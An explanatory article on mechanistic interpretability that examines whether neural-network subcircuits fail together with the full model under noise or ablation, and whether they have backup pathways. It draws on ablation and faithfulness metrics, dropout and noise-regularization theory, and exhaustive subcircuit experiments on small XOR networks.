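# Whether subcircuits of neural networks fail together under perturbation and whether they have backup pathways

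## The question and the concepts it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its answers by tracing the computation through its internal parts. Much of this research studies circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on some task when run alone. The full model is the complete trained network, and a circuit is called a subcircuit when it is compared with the full model. A full model can contain many subcircuits that do the same task equally well on ordinary inputs. It is much less clear that they still perform as well as each other or the full model when something disturbs them.

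*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts by an author writing as unruly abstractions, argues that nothing guarantees correlated degradation, in which the errors of a subcircuit and of the full model rise together under the same perturbation (any disturbance of the inputs, the internal values or the weights). The series studies networks so small that a program can check every subcircuit. It gives two reasons. Noise in the training data constrains how the full model approximates the task, but not how a subcircuit approximates the full model. Subcircuits also lack some of the full model's compensatory pathways, which are routes through the network that offset some of the loss when another part is missing.

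That argument contains three claims, and different experiments are relevant to each. The first claim concerns training noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the full model's output and doesn't score the subcircuits separately, so noise in the data cannot directly reward a subcircuit for being robust. It might do so indirectly, because a subcircuit shares its weights with the full model. Some kinds of noise, such as dropout, also come closer to training the parts themselves. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so each step scores a different reduced network.

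Whether failures are correlated must be measured. One counterexample would be enough to show that correlation is not guaranteed, but anyone who relies on circuits will want to know how much the errors differ, on which inputs and under which damage. The answer could also depend on whether a subcircuit is compared with the full model or with another subcircuit.

The claim about compensatory pathways is partly true by definition, because a subcircuit is a subset of the full model and cannot contain a connection that the model lacks. The definition does not determine whether the full model has any route that compensates for damage, how much of the loss such a route makes up, or whether it lies inside or outside the subcircuit.

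### What depends on the answer

Researchers use circuits to explain a model's behaviour and to change it. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) lists pruning, editing, steering and selective fine-tuning among the interventions that can start from a circuit. To edit a model, for example, an engineer works out a change on the circuit, where the effect is easy to follow, then makes the same change in the full model and expects the same result. If the full model has a compensatory pathway outside the circuit, that pathway can offset the change, and the edit then won't have the expected effect.

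A fault outside a subcircuit can also change the behaviour attributed to it. The third post of the series, *poking and editing the circuits*, gives the example of a subcircuit that researchers believe is responsible for a language model's refusals. If a hardware error alters a value elsewhere in the model, and the parts outside the subcircuit still influence refusals, then refusals may change even though the subcircuit itself is intact.

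A function removed from a model may later return. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), experimenters removed one piece of knowledge, labelled "Eiffel", from small language models, and then removed two unrelated pieces. In Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, the first removal raised the negative log-likelihood of the Eiffel material (higher means less probable) from 0.05 to 8.91. After the two later removals, it had fallen to 4.85. The recovery was partial, the model was tiny, and the result does not locate a backup pathway. But it does mean that a check made right after one edit may no longer be accurate after later edits.

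Circuits can also help predict behaviour. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified the 1% of units in each of 13 language models that contributed most to sums written in digits. They then measured how heavily the models used those units for the same sums written in words. Models almost always got a sum wrong when they barely used these units, and did better but still often failed when they used them heavily, so failure was easier to predict than success. The near-zero accuracy when the units were barely used also hints that these models seldom had another working route to the answer, though the study did not search for one.

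### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A plain stack of such layers is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The tiny networks in *Which Circuit is it?* are MLPs.

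Most language models are transformers, which treat text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from this stream and add their outputs back to it. An attention head moves information between positions, while an MLP block processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities.

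Much of the evidence on language models comes from one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and scored it by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. They traced most of the model's performance on the task to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

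More exactly, a circuit is a subgraph of the model when the model is drawn as a graph. In a small MLP, the nodes are neurons and the edges are the connections between them. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge means that one component reads what another wrote to the residual stream (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). In a small MLP, a node mask and an edge mask together specify a circuit. The node mask lists the neurons to keep, and the edge mask lists the connections to keep between them. Two subcircuits can have the same node mask but different edges.

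### Removing a part and measuring the loss

To run a subcircuit alone, a researcher has to replace the output of everything outside it, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but later components may depend on the output's usual level, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, which keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies. For a head that copies names, this keeps the information that the output is a name but removes which name it is. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a different input, so the value is realistic but carries the wrong information.

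Researchers also ablate single components inside the full model to measure how much each one matters. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures from the study of causation. The total effect is the change in the output when a component is altered and later components can respond. The direct effect is the change when all other components are held at their original values. The direct effect is fairly easy to calculate in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so each component contributes a separate term to a logit.

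One would expect the total effect of removing a useful component to be at least as large as the direct effect, since the removal should also upset later components that depend on it. Often it is smaller. Self-repair is the name for this result, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by subtraction:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

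Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that changes later in the network made up 0.3 of the missing 0.5.

A small total effect from ablating a component does not prove that another component compensated for the loss. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with the toy equation y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u, and f is the later computation. If f = −x, f always cancels x, so y is 0 whether or not x is ablated. Now suppose instead that f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. Then f contributes nothing until x is ablated, when it supplies the missing value, so y equals u in both conditions. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both networks, but only the second has a backup in the ordinary sense, meaning a component whose contribution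 grows when a primary component is gone. The term "backup" still needs care, because *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces apparent compensation on the IOI task to an opposition between components that is already active in the undamaged model.

Ablation can also mislead when a component has a real backup, because the backup can produce the same result once the component is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) borrows an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so removing her throw would not reveal that it caused the break.

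### Comparing a circuit with the full model

Faithfulness is the closeness of a subcircuit's behaviour to the full model's. Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's when it runs alone. Wang and colleagues measured |F(M) − F(C)| and got 0.46 for their 26 heads, which means that the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's 3.56. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a ratio instead, with ∅ standing for the model with everything ablated:

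faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model perfectly, and a score above 1 is also a mismatch. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 189 heads that reached a margin of +0.89, compared with +0.55 for the intact model. The circuit was an inaccurate copy to the extent that it outperformed the model.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation method as well as on the circuit, a problem examined in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024). *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 26-head IOI circuit has a faithfulness ratio of 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation.

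A circuit that reproduces a model's correct answers may not reproduce its errors, and an average score can hide this. GPT-2 small picks the right name in about 99% of IOI sentences, so an average over them barely reflects its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues scored the sentences the model got right and wrong separately, for the 26-head circuit and three circuits found by automated methods. Under mean ablation, the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The 26-head circuit matched 15.2% of the model's errors and, because there are only two names to choose from, answered correctly on the other 85% or so. These errors occurred on unperturbed inputs, so correlated degradation under perturbation is a separate question.

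Completeness brings damage into the comparison. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, side by side and gives the right answer if either of them does. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. Remove C₁ from the full model, though, and the model still works through C₂, whereas removing C₁ from itself leaves nothing. Their criterion is therefore that for every set of parts K inside a circuit C, the gap

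|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The circuit has to respond to each removal as the full model does. Nobody can try every K in a circuit of 26 heads, so they sampled. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's entire score.

Other authors use "completeness" for a narrower test, in which they ablate the whole circuit and measure how much of the behaviour the rest of the model still produces. This is the case where K is all of C. A circuit can pass this test and still respond wrongly when smaller parts of it are removed.

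### Two meanings of "has a backup"

A subcircuit's "backup" can be a pathway elsewhere in the full model that takes over some of its work, or a spare route within the subcircuit that lets it survive the loss of a part even when it runs alone. In the two-circuit example, C₁ has only the first kind of backup, but a subcircuit made of C₁ and C₂ has the second.

A researcher can look for a backup pathway outside the subcircuit by ablating the subcircuit within the full model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this a test of necessity, which measures how much the model loses without the circuit, as distinct from faithfulness, which measures how much the circuit can support alone. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post of *Which Circuit is it?*, treats the subcircuit as one component and the rest of the model as its environment, and counts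 the subcircuit as incomplete if the environment alone can restore the behaviour. A researcher can look for a backup pathway inside the subcircuit by running the subcircuit alone and removing parts of it.

Each kind of backup also leads to a different pattern of failure. If C₁ is damaged, it fails when run alone but the full model still works, so C₁ makes errors that the full model does not. The combined subcircuit, like the full model, still works after the same damage. But noise on the inputs reaches both C₁ and C₂, and since they are identical, it may break both at once. Finding a backup therefore does not show whether failures are correlated, because that also depends on where the disturbance enters.

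Whether a subcircuit's backup lies inside or outside it can depend on where the researcher draws the boundary. The 26-head circuit described by Wang and colleagues includes backup heads, which copy names when the heads that usually do so are ablated. The same paper tests a "naive" circuit that excludes these backup heads, making them a pathway outside the circuit. The omission can't be detected from faithfulness, since the naive circuit's gap from the full model is 0.1, smaller than the larger circuit's 0.46. It shows up when parts are removed, because the full model then does much better than the naive circuit.

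A search for the smallest faithful circuit tends to discard backups, since they add little while the primary components work. A subcircuit may therefore lack compensatory pathways because of how researchers selected it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) added eight heads to an incomplete circuit for the IOI task, choosing them for how they behave once the primary components are removed. This restored the circuit's missing response to ablation.

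## What theory says about training noise and shared failure

Let g be the task, f the full model and s a subcircuit, each treated as a function from inputs to outputs. On any input, the subcircuit's error is the sum of two differences:

s − g = (s − f) + (f − g)

Here s − f is the difference between the subcircuit and the full model, and f − g is the difference between the full model and the task. This is only algebra, but it makes the point about training noise in *Which Circuit is it?* precise. The training loss depends only on f − g, so two weight settings that produce the same f have the same loss, even if a given subcircuit works well under one and badly under the other.

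Training still changes s − f through the shared weights, but the loss doesn't steer that change. Any pressure towards good subcircuits has to come from something else, such as a penalty on large weights.

Training with noise on the inputs makes the network f accurate near each training input as well as at the input itself. The accuracy of a subcircuit s in that neighbourhood depends on how closely it matches f there. If f is within 0.1 of the correct output throughout the neighbourhood, and s is within 0.1 of f, then s is within 0.2 of the correct output. A good faithfulness score on clean inputs doesn't establish that s stays close to f throughout the neighbourhood, because s can equal f at every clean input and still diverge from it between them.

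The two differences can also offset each other. If f is 0.2 too high and s is 0.2 below f, the subcircuit is right. So a subcircuit can outperform the model it came from, and improving the full model doesn't necessarily improve the subcircuit.

### Input noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The classical analysis of noisy inputs is by Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Take a network with one input x and one output f(x), trained by squared error towards a target t. At each step, add to x a small random number ξ with mean 0 and variance η². For small noise, the output is approximately

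f(x + ξ) ≈ f + ξf′ + ½ξ²f″

where f′ is the slope of the output at x and f″ is its curvature. Now subtract t, square the result and average over the noise. Terms containing a single ξ average to zero, and ξ² averages to η², which leaves

average loss ≈ (f − t)² + η²(f′)² + η²(f − t)f″

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty on the slope. The curvature term can be negative, but Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum. Without noise, the best f(x) is the average of the targets that occur with x. Small noise shifts the best f(x) by an amount of order η², so f − t also averages to order η². The curvature term multiplies this by another η², which makes it of order η⁴ and negligible. Training on noisy inputs therefore has the same minimum as training on clean inputs with an added penalty of η²(f′)². With many inputs, the penalty sums the squared slopes over all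 of them.

The result holds for small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to get close to the average target. Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no tasks. If p is the predicted probability of "yes", the penalty is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the logit. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For a given slope, the penalty is therefore largest near the boundary between the two answers and very small where the network is already confident.

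In both versions, the slope is that of the full model f. The slope of a subcircuit s is f′ plus the slope of s − f, and the penalty reduces only f′.

Noise can also enter inside the network. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, analysed training that adds Gaussian noise to the inputs and to every hidden layer. For squared error, the main effect is a penalty of

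½ Σₖ σₖ² ‖Jₖ‖²

where σₖ² is the variance of the noise at layer k, and ‖Jₖ‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of the outputs with respect to that layer's activations. This penalty favours networks whose outputs change little when something disturbs their internal values, which sounds closer to robustness against ablation. But the outputs are still those of the full model. Ablation is also a large change, while the penalty describes the response to small ones.

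### Two subcircuits whose errors cancel

An invented example shows how far a subcircuit can be from sharing the full model's robustness. Let y be the right answer and n an irrelevant quantity in the input, with mean 0 and variance 1. The full model is the average of two subcircuits:

s₁ = y + 3n
s₂ = y − 3n
f = (s₁ + s₂)/2 = y

The full model's output does not depend on n and is always correct, but each subcircuit has an error three times as large as n. Adding noise to n during training would not reduce these errors, because f's slope with respect to n is already zero, and so is Bishop's penalty. The loss would be the same if the errors were 300 times as large as n.

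Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues explain in *Dropout* (2014) that during training, a unit can change in ways that make up for other units' mistakes, because the gradient for each weight depends on what all the other units are currently doing.

Ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions are averaged, also provide direct evidence. An ensemble resembles a full model with its members as subcircuits, except that the members are combined only at the output. For squared error, the ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus their diversity, which is the variance of their predictions around their mean. In the invented example, this is 9 − 9 = 0. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared training each member on its own error with training all members only on the error of their average prediction, which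 is how ordinary training treats the parts of a full model.

When ensembles were trained only on their members' average prediction, the members developed large errors in opposite directions. On four regression datasets, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. About half of this diversity came from constant offsets, with some members always too high and others always too low. Randomly removing some members harmed these ensembles much more than it harmed ensembles whose members were trained separately. The errors also cancelled less well on new data. On ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, an ensemble of five small networks reached 62.7% accuracy when trained on the average and 68.1% when its members were trained separately. These results show that cancellation can arise in practice, though subcircuits of one network may have less freedom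 to develop opposite errors than ensemble members do, because they usually share neurons.

### Measuring whether failures coincide

Whether s₁ and s₂ fail together depends on how failure is measured. Their errors are 3n and −3n, which have a correlation of −1, but the errors are always the same size, so whenever one subcircuit is far off, the other is too. Now suppose that the output is a yes-or-no decision given by its sign, that y is always +1 or −1, and that n follows a normal distribution. Then s₁ and s₂ are never wrong on the same input. When y is +1, for example, s₁ is wrong if n is below −1/3, and s₂ is wrong if n is above 1/3.

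| Measure | Result for s₁ and s₂ |
|---|---|
| Correlation of signed errors | −1 |
| Correlation of error sizes | +1 |
| Output off by more than 1 | Each on 74% of inputs, always both at once |
| Wrong sign | Each on 37% of inputs, never both at once |

The right measure depends on the purpose. Signed errors determine whether averaging two subcircuits would help. Coinciding wrong answers matter when one subcircuit is used to check another. Subcircuits degrade together if the sizes of their errors rise together. By that standard, s₁ and s₂ degrade together, but neither degrades with the full model, whose error is always zero.

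Two subcircuits can have the same average error rate at every noise level and still fail on different inputs. Suppose stronger noise raises the error rate of each of two subcircuits from 5% to 20%, and their error curves match perfectly. At the higher noise level, both could be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs, or on 4% if their errors were independent. The matching curves show only that the subcircuits are about equally robust.

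For right-or-wrong answers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between being wrong on one and being wrong on the other, then

share both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. A lower correlation does not guarantee fewer joint failures, because the error rates may be higher. Two subcircuits that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, are both wrong on 5.5% of inputs. If each is wrong on 25% of inputs and the correlation is 0.1, both are wrong on 8.1%.

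Gorbett and colleagues found a real example of this when they tested how often two language models classify the same false claim as true. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's classification from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate of joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

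Error rates can dominate other measures of overlap too. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, sets out an identity for any pair of models:

average error rate = share both wrong + ½ × share exactly one wrong

If noise raises the average error rate, at least one of the two shares on the right must rise. An increase in joint failures under noise is weak evidence of a common cause, because independent failures would also coincide more often.

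Raw agreement has the opposite problem, because two accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time, and who are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items. A measure called error consistency, used in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare neural networks with people, corrects for this:

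κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

"Agreement" here means that both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 0 means that errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and a positive κ means they coincide more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. This matters for a language model that can choose among thousands of tokens, but not for a logic gate with two possible outputs.

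### Errors with a shared source

The cancelling subcircuits are an extreme case. In a second invented example, each subcircuit's error has a part that both share and a part of its own:

error of s₁ = c + u₁
error of s₂ = c + u₂

The shared part c has variance 0.03, the separate parts u₁ and u₂ each have variance 0.01, and all three are independent. Each subcircuit's error then has variance 0.04, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. If the full model is again the average of the subcircuits, its error is c + (u₁ + u₂)/2, with variance 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.035. Averaging halves the variance of the separate parts but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the full model is only slightly more robust than either subcircuit.

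The same two subcircuits can have perfectly correlated or uncorrelated errors, depending on where the perturbation enters. Noise on an input or neuron that both subcircuits use in the same way contributes to c. If that is the only noise, the correlation is 1 and the full model does no better than its parts. Noise applied separately to each subcircuit's neurons contributes to u₁ and u₂. If that is the only noise, the correlation is 0 and the full model has half the error variance of each part.

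A subcircuit's errors correlate more strongly with the full model's errors than with another subcircuit's, because the full model contains the subcircuit. With both kinds of noise, the correlation is 0.94 with the full model and 0.75 between the subcircuits. With separate noise only, the correlation with the full model is still 0.71, although the subcircuits' errors are unrelated. A result about a subcircuit and the full model therefore can't substitute for a result about two subcircuits.

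Both examples follow one rule. If two subcircuits have the same error variance v and their errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

v(1 + ρ)/2

At ρ = −1 the errors cancel, at ρ = 0 the variance halves, and at ρ = 1 the variance stays the same. Real networks combine their parts in more complicated ways than averaging, so the rule illustrates the effect of correlation but does not predict how they behave.

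### Dropout trains the parts

Dropout differs from input noise because its loss applies to subnetworks. Srivastava and colleagues keep each neuron with a fixed probability, draw afresh for each training example, and update only the weights of what remains. After training they use the whole network, with its weights scaled down to allow for the larger number of active neurons. A network with N neurons contains 2ᴺ such subnetworks, all sharing the same weights. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) writes the objective as an expected loss over the random masks. With fₘ for the subnetwork that mask m keeps, training minimises

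average over m of loss(fₘ, g)

In terms of the opening decomposition, each step acts on the whole error of the sampled subnetwork, including its departure from the full model.

The difference is easy to see in the cancelling example. Replace the 3 with an adjustable number a, so that the subcircuits are y + an and y − an. Keep each with probability one half, and add up whatever remains. The four equally likely outcomes are:

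- both kept: output 2y, error y
- only s₁ kept: output y + an, error an
- only s₂ kept: output y − an, error −an
- neither kept: output 0, error −y

The ordinary loss is zero for every value of a. With dropout, the average squared error is ½(y² + a²n²), which is smallest when a = 0, so minimizing it removes the cancellation.

Internal noise discourages cancellation only if it enters early enough, on separate copies of n in the two routes. Suppose instead that training adds independent noise of a fixed size to the outputs of s₁ and s₂. The full model's output is then y plus the average of the two disturbances, whatever the value of a, so the noise creates no pressure to reduce a. Dropout discourages cancellation because the disturbance it causes is proportional to the activation, so large activations that cancel each other raise the training loss. Srivastava and colleagues found that multiplying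 activations by Gaussian noise worked about as well as dropping them.

### Which subnetworks dropout covers

The average loss over masks only weakly limits the loss under a rare mask. If the average loss is 0.01 and a particular mask has a probability of 1/16, the loss of that subnetwork can be at most 0.16, since anything higher would push the average above 0.01. In a network with four hidden neurons, each kept with probability 1/2, each of the 16 node masks has this probability. With 1,000 neurons, each mask has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the limit is too high to be useful. According to *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013), the vast majority of subnetworks typically never receive a training step.

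Subnetworks that dropout never samples can still benefit from the training of others, because all of them use the same weights. *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training* (Mianjy and Arora, 2020) proves that the average error rate of the subnetworks dropout does sample falls on new data roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training steps. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, and requires that the layer be wide enough and the two classes be separable by a margin in a suitable sense. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, new masks drawn from the same distribution also worked well in wide networks and less well in narrow ones.

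The dropout objective doesn't guarantee that a circuit researchers find later will be robust, though it might be. Dropout draws masks at random, whereas researchers search for circuits and often prefer small ones. With 1,000 neurons and a keep probability of one half, nearly every mask keeps between 450 and 550 neurons, and the chance of drawing one that keeps 50 or fewer is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Standard dropout also removes whole neurons, so it never samples an edge mask that cuts one connection between two neurons and keeps their other connections. Finally, dropout sets the activations of removed neurons to zero, while a researcher may run the circuit under mean or resample ablation.

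Dropout on its own also trains subnetworks on clean inputs, so it trains them to get the right answer with neurons missing, but not necessarily when the input is noisy. Combining dropout with input noise would train the sampled subnetworks for both conditions, with the same limits on which subnetworks are covered.

### Does a subcircuit lack compensatory pathways?

A subcircuit lacks any route that its mask cuts, but losing a route doesn't always make it less robust. In the cancelling example, the missing route would have removed the entire error. In the shared-source example, it would have lowered the error variance from 0.04 to 0.035, and if all the noise were shared, it would have made no difference.

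A subcircuit that lacks one of the full model's routes can be more accurate than the full model. Suppose the full model averages s₁ and s₂, whose errors are independent and have variances of 0.01 and 0.09. The average has an error variance of (0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.025, so a subcircuit that uses only s₁ does better. The same subcircuit could do worse than the full model under a perturbation that mainly affects s₁.

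Which routes the mask keeps has to be found by experiment. If a model has three identical routes and a subcircuit keeps two of them, the subcircuit has one fewer backup than the model, but it still works after losing either route.

A backup neuron can compensate for a missing component only if the subcircuit also keeps the connection between them. In the toy equation of McGrath and colleagues, y = x + f(x, u), the backup f can replace a missing x only because it takes x as an input. If an edge mask keeps both components but cuts the connection from x to f, then f contributes the same amount whether or not x is present, so it can't compensate for the loss. Two subcircuits with the same node mask can therefore respond differently to the same damage, and testing this requires running each one alone and removing x.

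## Experiments that enumerate every subcircuit of a small network

Running every subcircuit of a small network ensures that no better circuit or backup is missed, which a search of a large model cannot guarantee. *Which Circuit is it?* uses full enumeration to study which subcircuit best explains a network whose task is completely known. Its experiments were not designed to measure shared failure.

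The author trained small MLPs on logic gates, mainly XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The main network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output logit. Each hidden neuron applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network's answer is 1 if the logit is positive and 0 if it is negative.

Such a network has 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which ones to keep. The program went through the node masks and their edge masks to find subcircuits that answer correctly on all four clean inputs: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Several node masks passed, many of them not contained in one another, and each had several passing edge masks. Choosing the subcircuit with the fewest connections did not single one out, because some tied for the fewest but kept different connections. To keep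 the comparison manageable, the author represented each node mask by the edge variant that keeps the most connections, and returned to the other variants at the end.

### Training with and without noise

The author trained the XOR network under two regimes. Scenario A added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 to the training inputs. Scenario B used σ = 0.001, which is practically no noise.

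Suppose the ideal rule counts an input above 0.5 as 1 and one below 0.5 as 0. In Scenario B, the nearest boundary is 500 standard deviations from every clean input, so training covers only the four corners of the square. In Scenario A, the boundary is only 2.5 standard deviations away, so the training points spread over much of the square, and about 1.2% of them land where the ideal rule gives the opposite answer.

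In Scenario A, the full model and the two leading subcircuits, #34 and #44, all came close to the ideal boundary. Under noise, all the subcircuits began to disagree with the full model, but the test hardly distinguished #34 from #44. Their ranking also depended on the measure. Near the input (0,0), #34's logits seemed to follow the full model's less closely than #44's did, but #34 matched the full model's yes-or-no answers more often.

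The author then tried inputs far outside the training range. One transformation turns (0,1) into (0,10), where the right answer is still 1 because one input is high and the other low. These inputs did not separate #34 from #44 either.

In Scenario B, the full model gave correct answers at the corners, but its boundary deviated from the ideal one elsewhere, and its subcircuits deviated in different ways. The leading pair was now #44, which was more robust to noise, and #47, which did better on the transformed inputs. Some subcircuits also beat the full model at particular inputs and noise levels. Training did not determine the full model's answers away from the corners, so a subcircuit with a different boundary could be right there by luck.

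The leading subcircuits in Scenario A were clearly closer to the ideal boundary than those in Scenario B, which would not be expected if training noise did nothing for subcircuits. Noise therefore probably benefits subcircuits too, through the weights they share with the full model. This is compatible with the claim that nothing guarantees such a benefit, but it is evidence against reading that claim as a prediction that subcircuits will not benefit.

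The comparison is limited to one network per regime and the best two subcircuits of each, and subcircuits chosen for doing well will tend to look alike. Subcircuit #44 in Scenario A is also not the same computation as #44 in Scenario B, because the mask keeps neurons in the same positions but training gave them different weights. The author notes that regularisation can change which circuits a model relies on.

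### Disturbing neurons inside and outside the mask

The next experiments, on the Scenario A network, set individual neurons inside and outside the subcircuit to values either within their normal range or far beyond it. For a neuron inside, the test was whether the full model and the subcircuit changed in the same way. For a neuron outside, the test was whether the full model's behaviour stayed the same, as it should if the subcircuit accounts for that behaviour.

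| Neuron | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | #34 follows the full model slightly better than #44 | Most subcircuits still match |
| Outside the subcircuit | Little effect; #34 and #44 both pass | The match breaks for every subcircuit |

The two extreme tests gave different results largely because the disturbance enters in different places. An extreme value inside the subcircuit reaches both the subcircuit and the full model. It also pushes later tanh neurons to the flat ends of their range, which the author suggests is why nearly all subcircuits passed. An extreme value outside the subcircuit reaches only the full model. If the neuron is in the last hidden layer, its value is multiplied by a weight and added directly to the logit, so a large enough value can change any answer.

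The failures outside the mask therefore show that the excluded neurons are still connected to the output. They don't show that those neurons form a compensatory pathway, because the test disturbed the excluded neurons themselves and there was no loss for them to offset. A tanh neuron can't produce a value outside the range −1 to 1 by itself, so a test that exceeds that range models a hardware fault better than a noisy input.

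Ordinary values outside the mask hardly mattered in this network, but they can matter in larger ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested circuits in image classifiers with a verifier, a program that proves bounds for a whole continuous range of values instead of a sample. They found circuits by zero or mean ablation, then let the neurons or filters outside each circuit take any values that the full model could produce for a given region of inputs. The circuit stayed within a set tolerance of the full model in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset and the ablation method. This test is strict because a circuit fails if a single combination of values pushes it outside the tolerance.

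### Four patching scores

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* goes further by recording neurons' values in one run and copying those of the whole subcircuit, or of its whole environment, into another run. One run uses a clean input, and the other uses a different, "corrupted" input. This gives four scores, one for each combination of what is copied and in which direction.

| Score | Values copied in | Run that receives them | Score is high if |
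|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Subcircuit's clean values | Corrupted | The clean answer returns |
| Necessity | Subcircuit's corrupted values | Clean | The clean answer disappears |
| Completeness | Environment's clean values | Corrupted | The clean answer does not return |
| Independence | Environment's corrupted values | Clean | The clean answer remains |

Several subcircuits had perfect sufficiency scores, and several had perfect necessity scores. Only the two scores that concern the environment had a single top subcircuit, which was #34 in both cases.

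Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean subcircuit with a corrupted environment, while necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted subcircuit with a clean environment. The scores within each pair still disagree, and the difference must come from which side is copied. In ordinary activation patching, the copied neurons stay fixed at their recorded values, and the rest recompute and can react to them.

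In the completeness test, the environment's neurons stay at their clean values while the subcircuit's neurons recompute from the corrupted input. If a connection runs from the environment into a later neuron of the subcircuit, the clean environment can correct that neuron's value and so restore the answer. This can't happen in the necessity test, where the subcircuit's neurons stay fixed at their corrupted values. The same connections can have the opposite effect in the independence test, where a corrupted environment can corrupt a clean subcircuit through them.

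A separate route outside the losing masks that produced the answer by itself would have lowered their necessity scores as well as their completeness scores. Where necessity was perfect and completeness was not, the outside neurons more likely acted through the subcircuit, by feeding into its later neurons. This inference assumes the usual patching procedure.

A mask that keeps more neurons leaves a smaller environment, which gives it an advantage on both deciding scores. The scores also use only the four clean inputs, which form 12 ordered pairs when one input serves as the clean one and another as the corrupted one. The right answers differ in only eight of these pairs, so the scores can take few distinct values. No noise was involved, so the win for #34 is not evidence that it is more robust.

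All the edge variants of #34 tied on all four scores. The test may have guaranteed this, because edge variants of one node mask contain the same neurons, and copying those neurons' values within the full model gives the same result for every variant. The tie is no reason to expect the variants to fail together when each runs alone with its own connections cut.

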